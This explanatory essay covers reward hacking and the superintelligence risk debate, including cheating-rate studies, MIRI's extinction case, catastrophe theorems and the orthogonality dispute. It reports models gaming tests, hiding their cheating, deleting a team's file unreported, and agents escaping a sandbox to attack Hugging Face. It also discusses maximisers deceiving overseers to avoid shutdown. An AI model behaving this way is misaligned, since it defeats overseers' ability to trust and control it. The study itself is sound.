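*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports similar results for language models trained in four environments with loopholes. Without being told to, the models often learned to exploit these loopholes by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, copying text to raise their scores on an automatic metric, overstating their confidence in their answers, or changing a score field that the designers had left exposed.

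In some cases, training made the exploit more common while the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only performance would see no sign of the problem. The exploits transferred to other tasks to a limited extent, and other models picked them up when trained on the first model's outputs. The study does not show whether exploitation rises or falls with general ability.

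A model's inclination to cheat can also change without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with agents built on six advanced models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no teammates' submissions to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

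Part of that increase may come from ability, since agents can learn how to cheat from a teammate's example. But the cheating also carried over to a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Instructions can also reduce cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that strict warnings lowered the cheating rate across 22 models on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%. In both studies the models stayed the same, so the same level of capability can produce different cheating rates.

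### Cheating rates in December 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It compares 20 models on the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Some of the figures below come from Faisal and from 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker.

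| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

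Newer models generally cheat less than their predecessors. Opus 5.5's rate is less than a third of Opus 5's, and all the Gemini 4 models are below 20%, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. We can't tell whether greater capability caused this decline, because developers also know about reward hacking and have good commercial reasons to train against it. The two GPT-6.2 models are consistent with the training explanation, since Sol, the cheaper version, cheats about as rarely as Astra.

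The differences between the top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the exact order. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which overlaps with the results of several models ranked near it. A model could also have a low rate because it recognises the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model could still guess that a scenario is artificial.

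Other tests can give very different results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the British institute's capability evaluations. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. These tests differ in difficulty and in how easily an agent can reach the answers, so a rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios is a poor predictor of how Astra would behave on a month-long project.

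### Rarer exploits and worse ones

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless sets out to explain why reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter". It argues that any practical score simplifies a complicated human goal, so a valid proof and a convincing fake may receive the same mark. Strong optimisation then pushes a model towards whichever is easier to produce.

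As a claim about how often models exploit a badly stated goal, this fits the experiments in which researchers trained models on a flawed score, but it fits Gray Swan's results less well. A model that has become good at proofs may need little effort to write a valid one instead of a fake, and developers can also penalise fakes.

The survey's other claim, that the kinds of exploit become more serious, is more convincing. Wang and colleagues describe a progression from long-winded or flattering answers, through inventing reasoning and manipulating the evaluator, to tampering with the tests or tools. Weak models lack the skills for such tampering. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their score on a cybersecurity benchmark. None of the agents in Pan and colleagues' simulations could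 have done that, however strongly their training rewarded it.

Harm can therefore grow even as the rate of cheating falls. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's scenarios. If Astra's rare cheats were each more than 80 times as harmful as Flash's, Astra would do more damage per run. Readers could not see this in Gray Swan's percentages, because deleting another team's file and fooling a scoring program each count as one run with cheating.

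## Why is superintelligence expected to turn a small error in the goal into a catastrophe?

Suppose the paperclip factory's next system outperforms humanity in every field, and the manager again tells it to make as many paperclips as possible. Assume once more that the system is a maximiser and that this becomes its final goal. Even if it ran the factory superbly, it would make far fewer paperclips than it could by using all the Earth's iron. A clip contains about 0.6 grams of steel, and roughly a third of the Earth's mass is iron, enough for about 3 × 10²⁷ clips. At 2 million a month, the factory would need more than 10²⁰ years to make that many. Any plan that leaves the planet intact therefore scores practically nothing compared with the plan in Bostrom's story, in which the machine converts the Earth and then moves on to space.

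The manager's mistake was still a small one. Suppose each clip is worth one unit to people, but large numbers of clips use up steel, land and energy that people want for other things. If the system makes *n* clips in a month, let their true value be

*n* − *n*² / 200,000,000

| Clips made in a month | Score under the goal | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3 million | 2.96 million |
| 100 million | 100 million | 50 million |
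| 200 million | 200 million | 0 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | −4 billion |

In an excellent month, this factory would make 3 million clips, and the goal would overstate the true value by 1.5%. Nobody would notice that error in the accounts. At a billion clips, the same goal is disastrously wrong.

People who expect a catastrophe argue that superintelligence would change two things. Its best plans would lead to states of the world far from any that people have known, where a goal that had always matched people's wishes could conflict with them completely. Nobody would be able to correct the system afterwards. Either change alone would do much less harm. If the manager could still switch the system off at 100 million clips, she could stop it at the ideal moment. A system that nobody could switch off would still be useful if it could never make more than 3 million.

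The audits that made the general agent ask for permission would probably not help with a superintelligence. It could presumably forge an invoice that no auditor would question, and it might soon be able to operate without invoices.

Bostrom also describes an error that people might not want to correct. A superintelligence could create a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. People would recognise a planet of paperclips as a mistake, but they might not recognise this one.

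### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the position in which nobody can correct a system a *decisive strategic advantage*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The lead has to be over everyone else combined. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it still could not dictate what happened in Moscow.

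In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled". He expected it to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. It could also kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere. Tarsney's results suggest that the instrumental convergence thesis is most reliable for a system that expects to gain such an advantage.

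Superior intelligence does not guarantee such an advantage, because the system may have rivals. In the 2014 book, Bostrom connects this to the speed of the transition. Suppose two projects are three months apart. If the step from general AI to superintelligence takes a week, the leader finishes before its rival starts. If it takes ten years, the rival trails by only 2.5% of that time.

Rival systems would not necessarily protect people, though. Two equally powerful systems could stop each other from dominating the world while both ignored human interests, much as two mining companies can compete for a forest without either caring about the animals in it.

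### MIRI's case for expecting extinction

MIRI, the institute where Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked, makes the most pessimistic version of the case in *The Problem*. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively in the near term.

MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. In a week they would do about 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time. But it expects the system to plan carefully and rely on simulations, as designers of space probes do because real tests are slow and expensive. It also expects the system to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can build and test things much faster than human-sized equipment. The superintelligence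 would then win a conflict through better technology, as a modern army would against one from the 11th century.

A superintelligence that was indifferent to people could harm them for several reasons. People need air, water, food and sunlight, which it could use for something else. It might also see them as a threat, because they could build a second superintelligence with a different goal. MIRI thinks that even if it didn't, the heat and waste from its machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

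A rough calculation shows what that timescale would require. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Human power use would reach that level after about 13 doublings. If the extra power came from nuclear fusion, for example, the planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now, and would become roughly 50°C hotter. Machinery that doubled every week would get there in three months. If it doubled every ten years, as a fast-growing economy might, it would take 130 years, and people would have plenty of time to object. MIRI doesn't provide evidence for any particular doubling time. Some bacteria double in under an hour, so physics does not rule out weekly doubling, but nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself as bacteria do.

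MIRI also argues that practice on weaker systems may not help much. Developers make today's models behave acceptably by letting them fail and then correcting them. But a system with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a chance, and even a hostile system could behave well while weak. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Developers would therefore have to solve many of the problems on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a failure could be fatal.

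MIRI thinks the paperclip story is too optimistic in one respect, because developers are extremely far from being able to give a superintelligence any goal they choose, even a bad one. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and they ended up liking sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition before junk food was invented. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similarly unreliable stand-ins for what their developers wanted.

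Thorstad calls the step from a wrong goal to the disempowerment of humanity "the argument from misalignment", and explains why sceptics are unconvinced by it. Whether the argument works depends partly on what counts as misaligned. One definition he considers is "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. A paperclip maximiser clearly meets this definition, because it doesn't treat disempowerment as bad at all. But a system that overvalued paperclips and still gave proper weight to people keeping control of their future would also have a wrong goal, and it might do nothing worse than make too many paperclips.

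MIRI argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. Not knowing which goal it will have doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one, just as having two possible results doesn't give a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning. This is a good argument about goals chosen at random, but developers don't choose goals that way, so we need to know how much information about human values a goal must contain before it is safe.

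### Catastrophe between two baselines

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether an incomplete goal is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to identify conditions under which almost any goal would lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe.

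The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is a complete record of what the agent later observes, and the designer assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. She cannot write all these values down, so she gives the agent a proxy that scores each outcome instead. To represent extreme capability, the model assumes that the agent then learns perfectly how the environment works. The agent chooses the policy, or complete plan of behaviour, with the highest expected proxy score.

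The designer fixes the proxy before the agent starts learning. Marklund and colleagues call the proxy "consequentialist" because it depends only on outcomes. Their model does not cover rules that judge the agent's actions directly, for example by how closely they resemble a person's.

They define catastrophe as any performance below a safety threshold that lies between two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best result the designer can expect from an agent that has no information about the environment or her wishes. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The *primordial value* is the best result she can expect from an agent that has perfect knowledge of the environment and maximises a proxy containing no information about her wishes. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit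 that goal, perhaps beyond recognition.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent that made random changes would probably do little harm, because the staff would accept almost none of them. Now suppose a very capable agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. It scores very well on both measures, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

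An engineer who foresaw this could forbid changes to the limits and the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

In November 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy published a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which measures catastrophe by degree, relative to two reference values. The upper value is now the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent. The lower, called the *orthogonal value*, is the value of a very simple sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. If the upper value is 100 and the lower is 0, an agent that leaves the world at 40 has reduced its value by 60% of the difference between them. A robot that knocks over a vase reduces it by only a tiny fraction of that difference.

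The main illustration is the computer game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. A short program can destroy the city by filling the map with random blocks or with only air. If the player had a phobia of spiders, a malicious agent would build a city in which every building looks like a spider, but random blocks are very unlikely to produce that city. The example distinguishes indifference from malice. A planet of paperclips would be a catastrophe because it lacks nearly everything people value, even though a machine that hated people could do worse.

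### How much information a safe goal needs

A proxy can be right about nearly every outcome and still fail. Suppose an agent can choose among a million outcomes, of which 1% are safe. The proxy gives top marks to all 10,000 safe outcomes, but also to 9,900 unsafe ones, which is 1% of the unsafe total. It is right about 99% of all outcomes, yet an agent that picks any outcome with top marks has only about a 50% chance of picking a safe one. If just one outcome in 10,000 were safe, the chance with an equally accurate proxy would be about 1%.

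Theorem 1 puts a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's values. Let *t* be the safety threshold. Let *b* be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, which is close to zero if arbitrary goals nearly always produce worthless outcomes. Let *a* be the *attainability*, which is explained below. If the agent's performance reaches the threshold, then:

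information in bits ≥ (1 / *a*) × *D*

where

*D* = *t* log₂(*t* / *b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*) / (1 − *b*))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the designer must communicate to raise the agent's performance from *b* to *t*. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Marklund and colleagues say that in typical cases *D* is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome.

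Identifying one safe outcome is not enough, because the agent may be unable to bring it about. An outcome's average attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could produce it, averaged over all the environments the designer thinks possible. The attainability *a* is the highest such average for any outcome. If *a* is one in a million, the designer needs something like a contingency plan with a million entries, so that the agent can work down the list until it finds a safe outcome it can produce.

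A simple case shows why the two factors multiply. Imagine a million rooms full of sealed boxes, in which one box in 100 is safe to open. After the designer has written her instructions, someone locks the agent in a room chosen at random. The designer does not know which room it will be, so she must include a hint about every one of them. For the agent to have a 50% chance of opening a safe box, each hint must contain at least *D* bits on average. With *t* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01,

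*D* = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33

so she needs at least 2.33 million bits in total. This is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph from a phone.

That is still far more than the paperclip instruction contains. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has 35 characters, which take up 280 bits in ordinary computer text, so it falls short by a factor of more than 8,000. But a designer who supplied a large set of examples could easily exceed 290 kilobytes. With these values, the theorem rules out careless goals and leaves room for careful ones. The limit becomes prohibitive only when the values are much more extreme:

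| Baseline term *b* | Attainability *a* | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| One in a million | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 0.29 terabytes |
| 2 to the power of −8 trillion | One in a million | 500,000 terabytes |

The limit increases in proportion to 1/*a*, but only with the logarithm of 1/*b*, so making *b* ten thousand times smaller quadruples it. The proxy cannot contain more information than it takes to store, so its storage size can be compared with the limit. A neural network with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. If *b* is 0.01, the theorem rules out a proxy of that size only when the attainability is below about one in 7 trillion.

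Marklund and colleagues expect values this extreme because they define outcomes in such detail. For the power grid, an outcome includes every future request from the staff, all the incoming data and all the logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. The last row's value of *b* is based on this estimate and represents a safe outcome so rare that it takes a terabyte to identify. The agent also has little chance of producing one exact record, because it would have to match every request that people make. The contingency plan might therefore need millions or billions of entries, which would bring the total to millions or billions of terabytes.

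The theorem supports this estimate less firmly than the informal argument does. For *b* to be as small as in the last row, arbitrary outcomes must all have almost exactly the same value. If their values varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.002, *b* would be 0.001 and *D* would fall from 4 trillion bits to 4 bits. Such small differences would not help anyone find a safe outcome, so the true requirement might still be enormous, but the theorem would no longer prove that it is.

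### Outcomes that resemble one another

Theorem 1 also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good can infer nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single character in a log file. Examples are then nearly useless, because nobody can generalise from them. Real people's values are not independent in this way. Someone who wants the lights to stay on all winter wants it whether an engineer writes "OK" or "okay" in an email.

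Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it in Theorem 2, where they group outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The same formula then applies, except that *a* is now the attainability of a whole cell, the chance that the agent can produce at least one outcome in it.

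Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and each cell contains ten million outcomes. If each outcome's attainability is independent of the others', the chance that a cell contains at least one attainable outcome is 99.995%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or unattainable together, the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits.

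Marklund and colleagues choose the second possibility for their coding agent. They reason that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so generalising is unlikely to solve the problem. But outcomes can be equally desirable without being attainable in the same circumstances. The lights can stay on all winter in countless ways, and some of those ways will be possible whatever the engineers type. On that reading, the cell is easy to reach and the theorem requires almost no information.

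The better argument for this conclusion is that "the lights stay on" is really many cells. It includes futures in which the agent keeps the lights on by disabling the safety limits, bankrupting the town to buy spare generators, or locking out the engineers. A weak agent can't bring most of these about, so the designer doesn't need to mention them. A superintelligence could bring about many more, and the designer would have to distinguish them from what she wanted. How much information that takes depends on how many such distinctions people care about and how far those distinctions follow general principles. Neither theorem can determine this.

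Both theorems also assume that the outcomes people value are unrelated to the outcomes that are attainable. This fits badly with the follow-up paper's example that people need oxygen and evolved on a planet that has it. Human values developed in a world where people could satisfy at least some of them, so good outcomes may be easier to reach than the theorems imply.

### How long people would have to find mistakes

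The designer in these theorems has to provide all the information in advance. If she could watch the agent and correct its proxy, she could add each distinction when it began to matter. Marklund and colleagues propose research on this kind of correction, and prove that limiting an agent's capability can make an imperfect proxy useful. Both approaches take time, and designers would have little of it if general AI became superintelligence very quickly. In 2003, Bostrom thought the transition might take days rather than years, because a superintelligence could improve its own code and hardware.

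The best evidence about the current speed of AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

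Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

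METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Even so, the result surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

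A doubling does not by itself mean that superintelligence is close. If the pace stayed doubled, the next three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it doubled again every year, they would bring 4 + 8 + 16 = 28 years' worth. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the acceleration could compound. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that progress also comes from more computing power for training, so a doubling overall probably means that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes computers for experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her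 estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about 12. On a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would then arrive within a year.

The same assumptions also limit the speedup. If researchers' speed has to rise with the square of the rate at which algorithms improve, making researchers a hundred times as fast makes algorithms improve only ten times as fast, unless the company also gets more computers for experiments. Diminishing returns would reduce that further. Progress could still be very fast, but this is much less extreme than MIRI's scenario of a nation of scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and find ways around slow experiments.

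Other people expect a more gradual transition. When MIRI's essay *The Problem* appeared on the online forum LessWrong in August 2025, a critic objected to its claim that AI vastly outperforms people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. The critic said this had been false for chess, mathematics, writing code and recognising dogs in pictures, and a defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated. If AI systems were roughly as good as people at a broad range of work for several years before any became wildly superhuman, developers could study them and use them for safety research. The critic thought such a period, if it lasted three years, would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

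Another participant replied that extra time would not remove the first critical try. Someone who raises a dragon in a city may learn a lot while it is small, but however slowly it grows, those lessons must still apply on the day it becomes strong enough to burn the city down. Many things would change at once, and people would have seen or imagined only some of them beforehand.

The critic accepted that the situations differ, but not that the lessons would probably fail to carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The disagreement is partly about how likely safeguards are to survive each important change that nobody foresees. If there are six such changes and safeguards have a 90% chance of surviving each one, they have a 53% chance of surviving all six. If the chance for each is 99.9%, the overall chance is 99.4%. We can't tell from the dragon comparison which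 figure is closer to the truth.

Events since that discussion partly support both sides. One participant complained in 2025 that a Claude model was deleting tests it could not pass instead of fixing its code. Newer models generally cheat less, so developers seem to have used the time to reduce a known problem. But weaker models could not have carried out anything like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

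## Would a very intelligent system take a simple goal literally?

The most common objection to the paperclip story is probably that a very intelligent machine would not make such a stupid mistake. If it could outwit every government on Earth, the objection goes, it could surely work out that the factory manager never wanted the planet turned into paperclips.

People still describe the danger in a way that invites this objection. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt from Toby Walsh's book *God AI* published on 5 December, describes how a poorly thought-out prompt leads an advanced AI to disaster. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found he couldn't eat. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Walsh calls the paperclip scenario "the perfect execution of improperly specified objectives".

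In Ovid's version of the legend, the god Bacchus is sorry that Midas did not ask for something better, but grants the wish anyway. A superintelligence might likewise write a flawless account of what the manager wanted, and use it only to predict when she would try to switch it off. The objection therefore needs a further premise, that a system clever enough to understand what people want will also pursue it.

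### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a very simple one. When Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, he defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the goal is. Suppose a program predicts how many paperclips each plan would produce and picks the plan with the highest number. If an engineer puts a minus sign in front of that number, the program will pick the plan that produces the fewest paperclips, and it will be just as intelligent as before.

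The thesis draws some support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A very intelligent agent might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might never form those beliefs. It might even work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

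Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be a brilliant planner.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis is about which minds are logically possible, not how easy they would be to build.

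*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is partly fair. Bostrom adds that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with humanlike values. That is plausible if a programmer writes the goal in code. It seems much less plausible for language models, because they learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and nobody knows how to train one to care only about paperclips.

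### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn the common objection into a much stronger one. They reconstruct the standard argument for the danger from two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligence, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon examine a two-premise argument that superintelligent AI could drive humanity extinct. They think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means *general* intelligence, which is what people have, only more of it, and includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. In the second, it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reach a fixed goal. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion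 doesn't follow.

They argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't fix the argument. If the word means general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. A person brought up to maximise paperclips could think about that goal and give it up, so a system that thinks better than people should be able to do the same.

If intelligence means instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. A superhuman Go program is as harmless as Stockfish. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as the power supply and the people who control it. Müller and Cannon compare this with the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a system that can broaden its reasoning this far would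 stop short of questioning its own goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that stabbing its opponent would hurt, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

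They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could still do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. The paperclip agent with a mailbox and a budget might be such a system.

Other writers have questioned more directly whether intelligence is separate from goals. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that working out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence, and discusses the possibility of machines that can dissent about final goals. That may be a good aim for research, but redefining intelligence would not make a system safer, because a superb planner that could not judge its goals would be just as dangerous even if it no longer counted as fully intelligent.

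*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved together with values, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reasonable point about animals, but those values serve the organism itself. A rat, for example, uses its intelligence to meet its own needs, even when that means eating people's grain.

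### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence is instrumental, so both premises can use the word in the same sense. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, although he is unsure how often it would. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal is better, and its standard at that moment is the goal it already has. If someone asks a paperclip maximiser to consider protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to.

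| Situation | Paperclips if it keeps its goal | Paperclips if it switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone argues that ecosystems matter more | Up to 3 × 10²⁷, from all the Earth's iron | Almost none | Keep |
| A stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip unless it switches, and offers a heap of 10¹⁷ if it does | 0 | 10¹⁷ | Switch |

The threat in the second row is Häggström's own example, and it shows that a maximiser can change its final goal. Bostrom gives a milder case, in which an agent adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. In both cases, the change serves the agent's old goal.

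Häggström replies that AlphaGo+++ can consider every thought on the list. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it will conclude that killing everyone is not bad, and greater intelligence won't change this conclusion because it is correct. If "bad" means "causes suffering", it will conclude that killing everyone is very bad, but suffering doesn't affect its score. The program acts on the thoughts that help it win and ignores the rest, which explains the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary.

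Häggström also concedes that one of his earlier answers is a little circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. He answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. That answer assumes that a stable goal of that kind is possible.

A very intelligent system could not take a simple goal literally if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Someone who gave the first claim a 50% chance, and each later claim a 50% chance if the earlier ones were true, would give the combination a one in eight chance. On that estimate, it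 would remove at most an eighth of the risk.

Even a superintelligence that acted morally might not be safe for people. If the true morality were to produce as much pleasure as possible, it would have a moral reason to replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom considered this possibility in his 2014 book and suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

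Häggström's reply rebuts the charge that the argument is invalid. Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection *must* change a bad goal, and the human examples show only that it sometimes does. But Häggström has not shown that a real system would have one fixed goal by which it judges all its others.

### What reflection can change

Müller and Cannon also debated their paper with LessWrong readers in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* They said they interpreted the orthogonality thesis to mean that a system cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better. One critic replied that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. Another, who believes in objective moral truths, granted that a machine might discover that making paperclips was wrong, but asked why this would change its behaviour.

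A third critic tried to show what caring only about Go might be like. In the critic's thought experiment, everyone around you is a simulated figure with no feelings. The real human race, including your children, is in a secret prison and will be tortured forever unless white wins a particular game of Go. You would bribe the player with the black stones and take over the simulated world if that helped. You would still know what suffering and honourable play are, but neither would seem to matter in that game. A system that cares only about Go would behave the same way without any such story.

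Someone also proposed AIXI-tl as a counterexample. It is a mathematical model of an extremely capable agent whose goal never changes, though it needs far too much computation for anyone to build. The reply was that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, so its stability is not evidence that systems that can would keep theirs. This is correct, but it weakens the other half of the dilemma. If AIXI-tl can plan in almost any environment without reflecting on its goal, very broad competence does not require such reflection.

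The most useful suggestion in the debate was that ethical reasoning consists of weighing some desires against others. Reflection changes people's goals because they have many desires, which often conflict. A paperclip maximiser has only one desire, so it has nothing to weigh it against. A trained system with many different tendencies might be more like a person, and might well revise its goals as it became more intelligent.

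A system that revised its goals would not necessarily adopt good ones. One participant imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent and still favour their own countries, because history rather than logic determined which country each preferred. Häggström describes a similar possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. Reflection may be able to settle on any of several goals, and the one a system reaches may depend on the goal it started with. Developers would then have to give it a starting goal close enough to a good one for reflection to lead there.

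### Asking the machine what we meant

Bostrom's 2003 paper introducing the paperclip maximiser also suggests a way to avoid it. He wrote that people would not always need to define a goal in detail, because a superintelligence could help them determine "the real intention of our request". It could estimate how they would judge various outcomes if they had better memories and had thought about those outcomes for a very long time. He also expected a superintelligence to surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that moral questions have correct answers. His paperclip example did not assume that the machine would be bad at understanding people.

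Only a system that already has the right goal can be relied on for this help. Suppose the manager makes paperclips the system's final goal and then asks it what she really meant. It will know the answer, but it will tell her the truth only if that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom therefore considered the choice of the first top-level goal to be of the utmost importance.

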